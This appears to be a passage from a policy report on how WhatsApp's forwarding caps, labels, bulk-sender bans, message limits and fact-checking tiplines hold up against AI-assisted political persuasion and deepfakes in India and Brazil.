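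The table overstates the practical effect of going from 20 chats to five because it is calculated as if everyone forwarded to as many chats as the app allows. In that case, the lower limit would have cut forwards by at least 75 percent. The reported fall of 25 percent suggests that most people were already choosing five chats or fewer. If the average k fell by a quarter, an R of 2 would have become 1.5, still enough for a message to spread. The limit matters most for the minority who forward to dozens of chats, but they can still forward the same message again to five more.

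More persuasive content can also cancel out a cap. If four readers in a hundred forward an AI-made video instead of one, that fully offsets a reduction from 20 chats to five. R also doesn't measure the size of the initial audience. A party that can post to a million people in its own groups will reach about two million when R is 0.5, even if the message never goes viral.

### Simulations with real groups

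*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* simulated how a message spreads through real networks of public political groups to estimate how much caps slow it down. The researchers had joined 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, and collected images from 60 days before each country's election until 15 days after it. They treated groups that shared a member as connected.

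In the simulation, people start out "susceptible", become "exposed" when someone posts the message in one of their groups, and become "infected" if they share it themselves. The message starts with one random user. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. With a 10 percent chance of becoming infected after exposure and a 10 percent chance of sharing, the message reached the whole network within about 60 rounds under every limit. Lower limits delayed it, especially in the large Indian network. The paper reports a tenfold delay in one place, and in another a delay of up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256.

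The finding that caps do not stop a message follows partly from this model's assumptions. Users in the model never lose interest, so a message that can still be forwarded will eventually reach everyone connected to the network, however low the limit. To address this, a second version of the model made the message expire. With a limit of five, the message still reached more than half the users if it lasted 100 rounds, and nearly all of them if it lasted 150.

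About 80 percent of the images that appeared more than once in these groups disappeared within two days. Delaying such images can reduce how many people see them, because people lose interest before the images spread far. It also gives fact-checkers time to respond. But the delay may be too short for the most contagious content. When the simulation used the actual intervals between posts in India, a message under the five-chat limit exposed 60 percent of users within 200 minutes. The Indian data contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting, which probably explains some of that speed. In Indonesia the message took more than two weeks to infect 80 percent of users.

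While the five-chat limit was in force, Brazil's education minister claimed that universities were full of debauchery and naked people. Within 24 hours, the circulation of old, out-of-context pictures of nude students rose by 950 percent (Poynter, 2019). Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers behind the simulations, told Poynter that he had not expected the political groups to be so closely connected. Family groups are probably less connected, so a cap may work better there. The simulations cannot test this because they cover only public groups.

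### Could a cap raise the share of true messages?

A cap might help even if it doesn't completely stop any message from spreading. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) show mathematically in *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth* that limiting how messages travel can raise the proportion of true messages people receive, even though nobody checks the content.

In their model, a person tries to learn whether something is true from messages passed along chains of acquaintances. At each step, the message may get lost or its meaning may flip. They give a real example, in which a tweet inviting people to a "street style shooting", meaning a fashion shoot, at London's Oxford Circus turned within minutes into warnings about gunfire. Flips do the most damage when they mostly go in one direction, because after enough retellings the message reflects the bias of the people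 passing it on more than the original fact. Distant sources also outnumber close ones, because everyone has several acquaintances, who each have several more.

Suppose a claim starts out true, and at each step there is a 15 percent chance that someone changes it to false and no chance that anyone changes it back. After t steps, the message is still correct with probability 0.85^t, which is 85 percent after one step, 52 percent after four and 44 percent after five. If everyone hears from three others and the network is four layers deep, a recipient has 121 possible sources. Of these, 81 are in the outermost layer, and most of their messages arrive false. Altogether, the recipient hears 58 true messages and 63 false ones.

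A depth cap limits how many times people can relay a message. Blocking the outermost layer in this example leaves 22 true messages and 18 false ones. A breadth cap limits how many people each person passes the message to. If everyone hears from only two others, the paper's illustration gives 19 true and 12 false. The illustration slightly overstates the breadth cap's benefit, since the same probabilities would give about 16 true and 15 false on average. Both caps increase the proportion of true messages by removing most messages, including more than half of the true ones.

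The right depth for a cap depends on how lopsided the flips are. If a is the lower flip rate and b the higher one, messages are on average more often true than false up to a distance of T steps:

T = [ln(1/2) + ln(1 − a/b)] ÷ ln(1 − a − b)

With rates of 3 and 10 percent, T is about 7.5. If the two rates are equal, T is infinite and a depth cap only deprives people of information. Jackson and colleagues find that a platform that can cap depth at the right point doesn't need to cap breadth, but they warn that depth can be hard to track, especially under encryption. WhatsApp does track depth with a hidden counter, but after five forwards it only limits how widely a message can be forwarded and never stops the forwarding altogether.

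The result depends on several assumptions. The person believes whatever most messages say and cannot tell how far each one has travelled. Sources are scattered at random through a network without loops, and people are as likely to pass on a false message as a true one. The main difficulty in applying the result to AI-generated content is that it also assumes falsehood builds up through retelling. WhatsApp's forward button makes an exact copy, so a cloned voice is as false after one forward as after ten, and cutting off long chains would not raise the share of these copies that are true. The theorem applies better to rumours that people retype or summarise in their own words.

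The assumption that people pass on true and false messages equally may also be wrong, but in a way that favours caps. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker classify 2,019 highly forwarded items, then estimated how far each had spread. They saw only about 2 percent of groups, so they used the timing of posts to infer how items moved between those groups and a mathematical model to estimate the spread they couldn't see. By their estimate, misinformation, hate speech and propaganda reached nearly twice as many people as ordinary highly forwarded messages. A limit on long chains should therefore prevent more views of a typical harmful item than of a typical harmless one. The factor of two is rough because the model had to supply so much of each chain.

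### Whether "forwarded" labels change belief

The labels that accompany the caps are supposed to make readers more careful. In a Singapore experiment reported in *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?*, Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues (2022) showed 266 WhatsApp users two messages about homosexuality, one with a "forwarded" label and one without. Participants rated the credibility of the labelled message at 3.27 on a seven-point scale and the other at 3.47, a small difference of about a fifth of the typical spread between participants. The paper's test statistics are inconsistent with each other, but the difference would be statistically significant with either.

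The messages expressed opinions on a divisive subject, so the experiment does not show whether a label helps people reject a false factual claim. It also did not measure whether participants would have forwarded the message. WhatsApp funded the study through a research award.

In interviews and focus groups, people interpreted the label in opposite ways. Some became more cautious, while others took it to mean that nobody had tampered with the message. One participant thought two arrows made a message more reliable because more people had forwarded it. The label also made it less awkward for a participant to tell a friend that a message was false, because it was obvious that the friend hadn't written it.

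British users seem just as divided. In a survey of 2,000 people, the Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) found that only about 10 percent understood the labels as WhatsApp intended, to mean that the original source is unknown and the content may need checking. Another 10 percent or so thought they marked accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content. About half did not remember seeing the labels or were unsure what they meant. The most common misreading was that they marked viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. Because people interpret the labels so differently, the average effect on belief is probably close to the small one in Singapore, or smaller. The label also doesn't show whether a person or an AI system made the content.

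### Ways around the counter

The simplest way to avoid both the cap and the label is to save a picture or video and send it as a new message, which resets the count to zero. Fact-checkers in Brazil had already seen people doing this by July 2018, when Poynter wrote about the first limits. Copying and pasting text also avoids both. It may make the message more convincing, since some of the Singapore participants thought copying took more effort than forwarding and so seemed more sincere.

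*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users can easily get around the restrictions. When a file carried the "forwarded many times" label in one place, 59 percent of its duplicates elsewhere lacked it. Some users may have evaded the label deliberately, but the counter also follows each chain separately. The same video can be on its seventh forward in one group and its second in another, and the copy in the second group correctly lacks the label.

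Liu and colleagues' data also suggest that the counter misses a lot of spread. Messages that had a score of zero but appeared in more than one group had estimated cascades about as large as those of messages forwarded once. Some of these messages may be stock greetings that many people send independently, and others may come from one person posting the same file in several groups.

The cap also depends on the app enforcing it. If the counter is encrypted with the rest of the message, WhatsApp's servers cannot check it, and a modified app could reset it or ignore the limit.

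Broadcast lists and channels let a sender reach a large first audience without forwarding anything. In 2019, a user could send an original message to a broadcast list of up to 256 contacts. A channel post reaches every follower, and each follower can forward it to up to five people or groups.

### What the cap does to each form of AI persuasion

The cap works best against content that many ordinary people forward, such as a deepfake video. Most of them have no reason to evade the limit, and many won't bother to save and re-send a file. An organised campaign can get around the cap more easily by uploading the file separately to each of its groups, or by having an AI system produce fifty versions of the video, each with its own counter starting at zero.

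The strictest cap would have affected few of the AI images in Uttar Pradesh because they rarely became highly forwarded. It may matter more for realistic fakes.

A forwarding cap doesn't affect individually written variants of a message unless a recipient forwards one. It also has no effect on conversational persuasion, because a chatbot replies to each person and never forwards anything. Limits on how many strangers an account can message are more relevant to both methods. A strict forwarding cap could make these methods relatively more attractive to a campaign, although the campaign would have to find recipients itself instead of relying on supporters to pass the message along.

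### The cost to ordinary messages and to privacy

The one-chat limit restricts more harmless messages than harmful ones. Of the 2,019 highly forwarded items that the fact-checker classified in India, 1,149 were ordinary content such as greetings, advertisements, news, entertainment and religious messages. That is almost twice the 628 items (31 percent) in the harmful categories, which include 116 pieces of political propaganda that some users would call legitimate campaigning.

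WhatsApp admitted to the Mozilla Foundation that many of the limits affect harmless messages, and Meta said people forward jokes, prayers and public support for health workers. A fact-check that spreads from chat to chat faces the same limit as the rumour it corrects. This is a minor inconvenience for most users, who can keep forwarding the message one chat at a time. It is more serious for people who need to reach many groups quickly, such as flood volunteers or protest organisers.

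Caps reduce privacy very little. The only extra information that leaves the phone is the forward count, which goes to the next recipient with the message. That person learns that the sender did not write the message and whether it has come through a long chain, but not who sent it earlier. The company does not need to learn anything. When WhatsApp introduced its "forwarded" label in 2018, it said that it did not log how often people forwarded a message, according to BOOM's *5 things to know about WhatsApp's forwarded label feature*. It also said that it did not show users who had created a message, because doing so could endanger people who share private information.

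Users cannot turn off the counter or the cap, though they can get around them by saving a file and re-sending it. It would be hard for the company to secretly use the cap against particular content, because the counter contains nothing about what a message says. The company could lower the limit in one country during an election or protests, just as it set a lower limit for India in 2018, but users would notice as soon as they tried to select another chat. Adding the identities of earlier senders to the counter would be more worrying, because it could then be used to trace messages.

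## Limiting automated accounts and bulk senders

A forwarding cap does not limit a campaign that writes to each voter separately. But such a campaign needs accounts that contact many people, and a messaging company can see how an account behaves without reading its messages. WhatsApp looks for and bans accounts that behave like machines or mass mailers. Using AI to reword a message a thousand times does not evade this detection, because the company isn't comparing texts.

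### What gives an account away

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company checks an account when it registers, while it sends messages, and when other people block or report it. To register, a user has to enter a code that WhatsApp sends to their phone number. By then the company knows the number, the IP address and the mobile carrier. It checks whether someone has recently abused a similar number and whether the same network has a history of suspicious activity. Over three months around the start of 2019, about 20 percent of bans happened at registration, before the account had sent any messages.

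After registration, the most obvious sign of automated or bulk sending is speed. WhatsApp gives the example of a five-minute-old account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds. It automatically bans such accounts, along with those that quickly create dozens of groups or add thousands of people to existing ones. A new account that messages dozens of people who haven't saved its number is harder to judge, because it might belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new number. WhatsApp then considers how suspicious the registration looked. It also checks for the "typing" notice it normally shows while someone writes. An account that keeps sending messages without ever triggering the notice may be running on software.

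Blocks and reports also count against an account, but people can coordinate reports to get an opponent banned. WhatsApp therefore gives more weight to a report if the reported account was a stranger that wrote first. If the reported person did not start the conversation, WhatsApp checks whether the reporters coordinated.

WhatsApp's machine-learning models combine hundreds of these signals. The company trains them on accounts it has already banned, so if it caught earlier spammers after 50 messages, it should catch similar ones sooner. The models run on the company's servers, so a modified app cannot switch them off, though it can switch off the forwarding counter.

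AI makes some of the signals less reliable. In 2019 WhatsApp could hope that spammers lacked the skill to fake a typing notice, but a coding agent can now write the software to do it. Chatbots can also slow down and remain persuasive. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI that took a minute and a half over each short reply was still about as persuasive as elite debaters. At that pace an account sends 40 messages an hour, which is a high rate but one a person could reach. It will be harder to fake a history of friends who have saved the account's number and write to it first, so signals about relationships should stay useful for longer than signals about speed.

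### What the ban figures show

In early 2019 WhatsApp, which had 1.5 billion users, was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour. More than 75 percent of those accounts had no recent user report against them. By 2021 WhatsApp was banning an average of around eight million accounts a month worldwide, according to Daily Excelsior's *Over 2 mn Indian accounts banned by WhatsApp in Oct*, and it attributed more than 95 percent of bans to automated or bulk messaging.

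Indian law requires WhatsApp to publish monthly figures for the country. Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* reports 5,470,958 banned accounts in April 2026, nearly 1.35 million of them (about 25 percent) banned before any user had reported them. In June 2025, the share was about 20 percent of more than 9.8 million bans, based on figures in NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June*.

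The 75 percent and 25 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that early detection has fallen. The older figure, 75 percent, is worldwide and counts accounts without a *recent* report, while the Indian figure counts only accounts that WhatsApp banned before any report. This difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Abuse in India may differ from abuse elsewhere, or senders may have become better at looking normal until somebody complains. Either way, most of the accounts banned in India seem to have been reported by at least one user first.

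The totals are a poor measure of success because one operator can lose a thousand accounts and carry on with new ones, and WhatsApp cannot count the accounts it misses. They also don't separate political campaigns from scams. Before India's 2019 election, a Reuters investigation found that political activists were using WhatsApp clones and software tools to get past the anti-spam limits, as Arab News' *WhatsApp threatens legal action against public claims of messaging abuses* (2019) recounts. WhatsApp responded by threatening legal action, starting in December 2019, against bulk senders and anyone who helped them. According to TechCentral, it was prepared to sue even on evidence from outside the app, such as a firm's advertising.

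### A monthly limit on unanswered messages

In October 2025 WhatsApp announced a test of a monthly limit on messages to people who don't reply. Engadget's *WhatsApp will test a monthly cap on messages ignored by recipients* explains that each message to someone who hasn't replied counts toward the limit, and that a reply removes that person's messages from the count. The limit covers individuals as well as businesses, and users will be able to check their count in the app's settings, according to WABetaInfo. Ongoing conversations are not affected. WhatsApp had not yet chosen a number and planned to try different ones in several countries (MacRumors, *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam*, 2025).

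For a campaign that writes once to each stranger, the number of accounts it needs per month is:

accounts = strangers × (1 − share who reply) ÷ limit

Suppose the limit is 100 unanswered messages per account. To reach a million strangers who all ignore it, a campaign needs 10,000 accounts. If WhatsApp's other checks catch each account after 50 messages, the campaign needs 20,000. Sending everyone a second message also doubles the number of accounts needed.

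At an assumed price of one dollar each, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000, or one cent per stranger messaged. That is expensive for a hobbyist but perhaps not for a political party. Hiding the accounts is harder, because accounts that one operator registers in bulk tend to share networks and have similar phone numbers, which WhatsApp checks at sign-up.

AI that draws more replies weakens the rule, though at first it only modestly reduces the number of accounts a campaign needs. If better-written openings raise the share of people who reply from 2 to 20 percent, the campaign needs 8,000 accounts instead of 9,800. Even if half of all strangers replied, it would need 5,000. The greater weakness comes after the reply, because a bot can open with a harmless question, such as whether this is the number for the local football club. Any answer, even "no", clears the tally and apparently turns the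 exchange into an ongoing chat, in which the bot can argue for as long as the person keeps reading. So the rule limits how many strangers a campaign can approach, but it does not limit the campaign's attempts to persuade those who reply, who are the people most likely to be persuaded.

Governments can make accounts more expensive. In DoT (2025), India's telecoms department directed messaging companies to ensure within 90 days that an account works only while its original SIM card is active in the phone, and that web sessions log out at least every six hours. The department was targeting fraud, much of it from abroad, but the SIM requirement would also affect propagandists who buy a phone number, use it once to receive the verification code and then throw the SIM away. It would also tie each account more closely to the identity document its owner showed when buying the SIM. The six-hour logout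 could interrupt data donation in India, because WhatsApp Explorer relies on a linked session that lasts up to two months.

### Chatbots on the business platform

Companies that want to message customers in bulk are supposed to use WhatsApp's business platform, which has its own limits. Under Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a business can qualify for a limit of 2,000 by verifying its identity, or by sending 2,000 messages to different people within 30 days using templates with a high quality rating. Meta reviews the quality of the business's messages before approving the increase. Meta also caps the marketing messages each user receives, partly according to how many the person has recently read, and delivers none to US phone numbers.

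In January 2026, Meta's terms began to bar companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant from the WhatsApp Business Platform, although a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. The rule drew scrutiny from competition authorities because Meta AI stayed in the app while its rivals had to leave. In December 2025, Italy's authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the rule, and the European Commission had opened an investigation. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, updated on 15 October 2026, sets separate prices for these companies, so at least some of them can now operate there by paying.

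Neither the ban nor its relaxation has much effect on covert persuasion, because a bot that poses as a neighbour runs on an ordinary account, outside the business platform and against WhatsApp's terms. The prices may matter more to an organisation that runs an open, official chatbot. Since 1 October 2026 Meta has again charged all businesses for each service message (a reply to a customer), so a bot that needs twenty replies to persuade someone costs twenty times as much in message fees as one that sends a single reply.

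### Brazil moves from bulk messages to channels

During Brazil's 2018 presidential race, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that businesses were paying marketing firms to send bulk WhatsApp messages against the Workers' Party. The Superior Electoral Court later prohibited campaigns from sending bulk messages to people who had not consented. In 2021 it dismissed cases against the winner, Jair Bolsonaro, over the 2018 messages for lack of sufficient evidence. Bulk messaging through encrypted chats is hard to prove in court, since the messages are on recipients' phones and the sender may be a contractor with no visible link to the candidate.

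By October 2026 the court was focusing on channels, which WhatsApp can inspect, unlike encrypted chats. The congressman André Janones had created one called Exército do Lula ("Lula's Army"), which supported President Lula's re-election. The campaign of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, accused the channel of spreading disinformation, and the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended it. *TSE estuda desativar canais políticos no WhatsApp 48h antes da eleição* (Pontes, 2026) reports that another judge restored the channel, finding no grounds for the suspension and ruling that Nunes Marques had used the wrong procedure. It adds that Nunes Marques then suspended the channel again, this time because nobody had registered it as a campaign channel, and lifted the suspension once Lula's campaign did so. Alcântara (2026), in *Exército do Lula*, reports that in the second suspension he blocked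 new posts and told Meta to monitor the channel, an order he could not have given for an encrypted family group.

The court then changed its rules. It dropped a 48-hour wait between registering a channel and using it, for the period between the two rounds of voting (Mendes (2026), in *Após caso 'Exército do Lula', TSE derruba prazo de 48h*). On 16 October it unanimously set six criteria for deciding whether a channel belongs to a campaign, which Jornal 24 Horas' *TSE define regras para canais no WhatsApp durante a campanha eleitoral* (2026) lists. A channel has to register if the campaign does any one of these things:

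- funds it;
- lends it staff or supplies it with videos, images or scripts;
- gives it technical help;
- advertises its link on official profiles;
- receives followers from it in a coordinated way;
- advises it on how often to post or what targets to meet.

Supporters who act on their own do not have to register, even if they repost official material. According to *Brazil Court Sets Rules on Campaign Channels* (Fonseca, 2026), the court also set a daily fine of US$99,000 for Meta.

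These criteria concern who is behind a channel, so they apply equally to AI-made and human-made posts. The rules cover a supporter who generates deepfakes from a script the campaign wrote, but not one who comes up with the same deepfakes independently. The court could not tell these cases apart by inspecting the posts, so it would need payment records or private messages.

The court's vice-president, André Mendonça, then drafted a much more drastic proposal, which would have switched off every political channel with more than 200,000 followers from 48 hours before the runoff on 25 October until 24 hours after it. His office argued that those hours leave no time to answer or correct illegal content, and he noted in the draft that paid campaign posts already face the same restriction. Pontes reports that the office called the criteria objective and impersonal. But the block would have silenced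 Exército do Lula, with seven million followers, and its rival Tropa do Flávio, with two million. More than 100 legal experts told the court that it would alter the race (Morales, 2026, *Legal Experts Warn Court on WhatsApp Ban*). Nunes Marques said the same day that the court would not impose the block, according to Brasil de Fato's *Nunes Marques descarta votar veto a canais políticos de WhatsApp* (2026).

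Fonseca (2026) reported in *Brazil Court Says No WhatsApp Channel Ban* that, two days before the vote, Lula's campaign was contesting a suspension while the court insisted it had ordered no channel removed. Maia (2026) wrote in *Sem citar 'Exército do Lula', TSE diz que não determinou derrubada* that the judges had meanwhile met the platforms and asked them for more staff and equal treatment of the candidates.

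The block in the draft was a poor remedy, although it was reasonable to worry that a convincing deepfake on the eve of a vote could reach millions before any fact-checker got to it. The block would have stopped honest posts, including a campaign's own denial of a deepfake, along with false ones. With a few weeks' notice, a campaign could divide seven million followers among 35 channels to stay within the threshold. Anything followers had already copied into their private groups would have kept circulating. Suspending a channel can also draw attention to it. Exército do Lula had just over four million followers when the court set its criteria on 16 October and seven million five days later, although interest in the runoff must explain part of that increase.

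### Real volunteers and wrongly banned users

Behavioural detection works worst against a campaign with many real supporters. If 10,000 volunteers each send an AI-written message to 100 people they know, they reach a million people, as many as the 10,000 fake accounts in the earlier example. But each volunteer has an old account and a normal contact list, and the recipients know the sender and often write back, so no account behaves unusually. Limits on bulk senders therefore most affect outsiders, such as a foreign influence operation or a small group with money but few members. They would barely affect a party like the BJP, which has volunteers and a network of WhatsApp groups.

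Some people lose their accounts despite having done nothing wrong. On 3 August 2026 WhatsApp locked an unknown number of users out of every feature while it reviewed their accounts. It said such reviews typically took up to 24 hours. "Sometimes we get this wrong," a spokesperson told NDTV (2026). One user wrote that her work depended on WhatsApp, according to The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026).

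Lifting a ban doesn't always restore a user's access to their data. In the Delhi High Court case *Reepak Kansal versus Union of India and Ors* (2026), three lawyers told the judge that WhatsApp had lifted their bans but they still could not reach their old data. The judge accepted that their grievance might not be fully resolved and sent them to a government appeals committee.

Nobody outside the company knows how common such mistakes are. WhatsApp received 9,421 ban appeals through its Indian complaints process in April 2026 and took action on 486 accounts across complaints of every kind, so at most about 5 percent of those appeals succeeded. The low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the appeals process is poor. The appeals amount to only 0.2 percent of that month's bans, but wrongly banned people may not know the process exists. If even 1 percent of the bans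 were mistakes, about 55,000 people in India wrongly lost their accounts that month.

### What the company learns from behaviour

Message content leaves the phone only when someone reports an account. Most of the other signals come from information that the servers already handle to deliver messages, but using them can still do harm. To judge whether an account is writing to strangers, WhatsApp has to compare its recipients with the address books that those recipients have uploaded. To enforce a monthly limit on unanswered messages, the phone or the server has to keep a record for weeks of whom the account wrote to and who never replied. A modified app can erase a record kept on the phone, while a record kept on the server gives the company a list of people whom a user tried and failed to reach. For a journalist, that list might include every source who refused to talk.

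All this information is available mainly to WhatsApp and to any authority that can legally compel it to share its records. Users can refuse to upload their contacts, but the only way to stop the company from monitoring their behaviour is to leave the app.

The method is also easier to abuse than a forwarding cap, which every user sees in the same form. A strike committee that sets up thirty groups in one evening and messages hundreds of colleagues behaves much like a spammer. If a government pressed WhatsApp to treat new groups in one city more strictly, the organisers would see only the generic notice that their accounts were under review, and could not tell that decision from an ordinary mistake.

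## Running a tipline for suspicious messages

A tipline is an account where users can send suspicious messages and receive a fact-check. Forwarding caps and account bans work without anyone reading a message, but somebody has to see a message's content to judge whether it is false or AI-made, and in an encrypted chat only the participants can supply that content. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues note in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (2022) that WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app in late 2021.

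### From tip to reply

Suppose a woman receives a voice message in which a minister seems to announce that her district will vote a week late. She forwards it to a tipline, and a bot asks her to confirm that she wants a fact-check. Software then compares the recording with earlier tips and published fact-checks. If it finds a match, it sends her the existing fact-check at once. Otherwise, the recording goes into a queue for a fact-checker, who decides whether it contains a claim that evidence could settle, looks for the original recording or an official notice, and writes a verdict. The software sends the verdict to her and to anyone else who submitted the same item.

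Matching lets a small staff answer many people. During India's 2019 election, a false message told voters missing from the electoral roll to ask for a "challenge vote". It reached one tipline 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages, but a fact-checker would have needed to investigate it only once. Many viral messages may need no new investigation. Around the time of the 2024 election, Kiran Garimella said fact-checkers had already dealt many times with 40 percent of the viral content people were forwarding, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

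### Matching words, pictures and sound

For text, a language model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Engineers train multilingual models so that a Hindi sentence and its English translation get similar lists. The software then measures how closely two lists, A and B, point in the same direction:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but in a two-number example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) score 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. Kazemi and colleagues treated two messages as the same claim if they scored at least 0.9.

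At that threshold, their model had an F1 score of 0.73 across seven languages used in India, and 0.85 for English and Hindi. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of real matches the software finds, and a perfect score is 1. Speakers of the other languages are therefore more likely to wait for an answer that already exists, or to receive the wrong one. A journalist read three messages from each of the 559 largest groups of matched texts, and in 98 percent of the groups all three made the same claim. This check did not measure how many matching messages the software had failed to group. For example, a rumour that three blue ticks on WhatsApp mean the government has seen a message ended up in two separate groups.

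Embeddings should help against a campaign that has a chatbot reword one false claim a thousand times, because the meaning stays the same. The 213 versions of the "challenge vote" message are the closest real example, although people presumably wrote those. But if the chatbot gives each voter a different argument, the messages differ in meaning and should not match. Embeddings can also miss a small change that reverses a claim, such as an added "not", so a fully automatic reply carries some risk.

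For pictures, the software uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the file. Meta's PDQ algorithm records a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. (The 2022 paper gives 64, apparently by mistake.) Kazemi's team counted two images as the same if fewer than 31 of these digits differed. Two unrelated photographs would differ in about half of the digits. This method works for a fake photograph that people forward, but if someone uses an image generator to make twenty pictures of the same fake arrest, the pictures may be too different to match.

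More than 40 percent of the images sent to the 2019 tipline were photographs of newspapers or other pictures containing text. Software can extract this text, or transcribe a voice message, and then compare embeddings to match a tip in one format with a fact-check of a message in another. Transcription errors make a match less likely.

### What the 2019 tipline received

The 2019 tipline was part of Checkpoint, a research project that WhatsApp commissioned from the Indian organisation PROTO. In four months it received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were distinct: 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links. Kazemi and colleagues compared them with messages that Garimella and Eckles had collected from public political groups over the same months.

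The tipline had received 67 percent of the images shared more than 100 times in those groups, and 23 percent of equally popular texts. Published fact-checks and the tweets they discussed matched only 10 percent of those texts (12 out of 119). Fact-checkers who look for rumours mainly on open social networks evidently miss much of what circulates on WhatsApp.

Three-quarters of the distinct images sent to the tipline never appeared in the public groups. Some probably came from private chats that researchers cannot join, which would make the tipline a useful supplement to other ways of measuring what circulates. Others may have been irrelevant; nobody checked whether each image made a claim. Only 257 of the 559 largest clusters of texts contained a checkable claim. The rest were mostly advertising, spam and messages about the tipline itself.

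When an image appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, it reached the groups first about half the time. Among the 10 percent of images shared most in the groups, about 80 percent reached the tipline first. Even these may have spread through private chats before anyone sent them to the tipline.

Even an instant fact-check would have come too late for most shares, because only 39 percent of image shares and 32 percent of text shares in the public groups came after the first tip. These figures seem low beside the 80 percent because they include less popular images and the popular ones that reached the tipline late.

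Checkpoint promised replies to only some of its users. Gadgets 360 sent it several links and a few photos, and had received only automated answers when it published its article. Replying selectively is reasonable for a research project, but people who get no answer have little reason to send another tip.

### Three days for an answer

By 2021 several Indian fact-checkers were running permanent tiplines. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied those of the six organisations in the Ekta consortium from March to May 2021, when four states and one territory voted during a severe wave of Covid-19. They examined 580 text claims from 451 users:

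| Language | Claims | Users | Average days to a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 271 | 237 | 2.15 |
| Hindi | 199 | 173 | 2.98 |
| Telugu | 110 | 61 | 3.2 |
| All | 580 | 451 | 2.92 |

Some people wrote in two languages, so the user counts for each language add up to more than 451. The paper reports an overall time of 2.92 days, but the three language averages imply about 2.6. Either way, fact-checkers needed two to three days for a typical claim. They dealt with about 94 percent of claims within four days, and a few took weeks.

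That is slow compared with how quickly rumours spread. In 2019, half of all the tips about a given text claim arrived within five hours on average, and 90 percent within 128 hours, or a little over five days. Most repeated images in public groups stop circulating within two days. So by the time a typical new verdict is ready, most people who will ask about the claim have already done so, and many who saw it have lost interest in it. The tipline is much more useful when a rumour returns, because it can then answer immediately.

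In 384 of the 580 cases (66 percent), the fact-checkers gave no real verdict and answered with a label such as "out of scope", "inconclusive" or "please send more". They rated 105 of the others false, 33 partly false and 58 true. Some tips, such as a question about the capital of India, contained nothing to check. The study covers only text that fact-checkers had processed, and text made up about 38 percent of tips. Videos and voice messages may well take longer.

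No user in the sample had sent claims to more than one organisation. If the six organisations do not share their records, they may each investigate the same video, while a user of one tipline waits for an answer that another organisation already has. Shahi and Hale therefore recommend closer collaboration.

### A tipline for deepfakes

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit in India runs a tipline for audio and video that users suspect of being AI-made. It opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began, and Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) describes it as a joint project with the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of fact-checkers. Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, says in *Year of elections* that staff review each file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, they send the file to outside forensic experts.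 The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the user.

The three-tool rule reduces the risk of false accusations but misses some fakes. Suppose the unit uses five tools, each of which catches 60 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine recordings. If their errors are independent, at least three tools will flag 68 percent of fakes and fewer than 1 percent of genuine recordings. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because tools with similar training data are likely to make the same mistakes.

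The experts are needed because the tools often disagree. *What is the DAU* (2026), by Tattle, the Indian group that prepared the unit's data for release, describes contradictory results as one of the main difficulties. Background noise or music makes cloned voices harder to detect, according to Raina. Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the fact-checking organisation Factly, says in an article on Magzter that existing detectors cannot conclusively identify a synthetic video shorter than ten seconds. The article describes a clip with fabricated voices that had spread widely in WhatsApp groups across India before it reached his newsroom.

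Raina reports that the unit had received "hundreds" of different audio and video files by shortly after the 2024 election. Checkpoint received tens of thousands of images and texts in 2019, though it accepted more kinds of content. Raina doesn't say what share of the files was AI-generated or how long a verdict took on average. She told Context that most of the flagged content had been altered by simple methods and some contained an AI element. She also saw more videos with a synthetic soundtrack than full deepfakes.

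Many of the tips had nothing to do with politics. Arunn, Singh and colleagues report in *Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* that almost a third of what the unit received during the election concerned the election. Most of the AI-manipulated items the unit described in a later quarterly report used famous people to promote fake gaming apps and investment platforms.

The unit decides whether someone used AI, not whether a claim is true, so it adds fact-checks from its 12 media partners to its reports. It also passes evidence to the companies whose tools people misuse, and Raina says the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs has banned a series of users as a result. Such bans can prevent further fakes, whereas a report to one user only corrects a fake that is already circulating.

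### How much of the workload is AI

Project Shakti, a coalition of fact-checkers and publishers, monitored misinformation during India's 2024 election campaign. Only 2 percent of the stories it reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI-generated content, according to Tech Policy Press.

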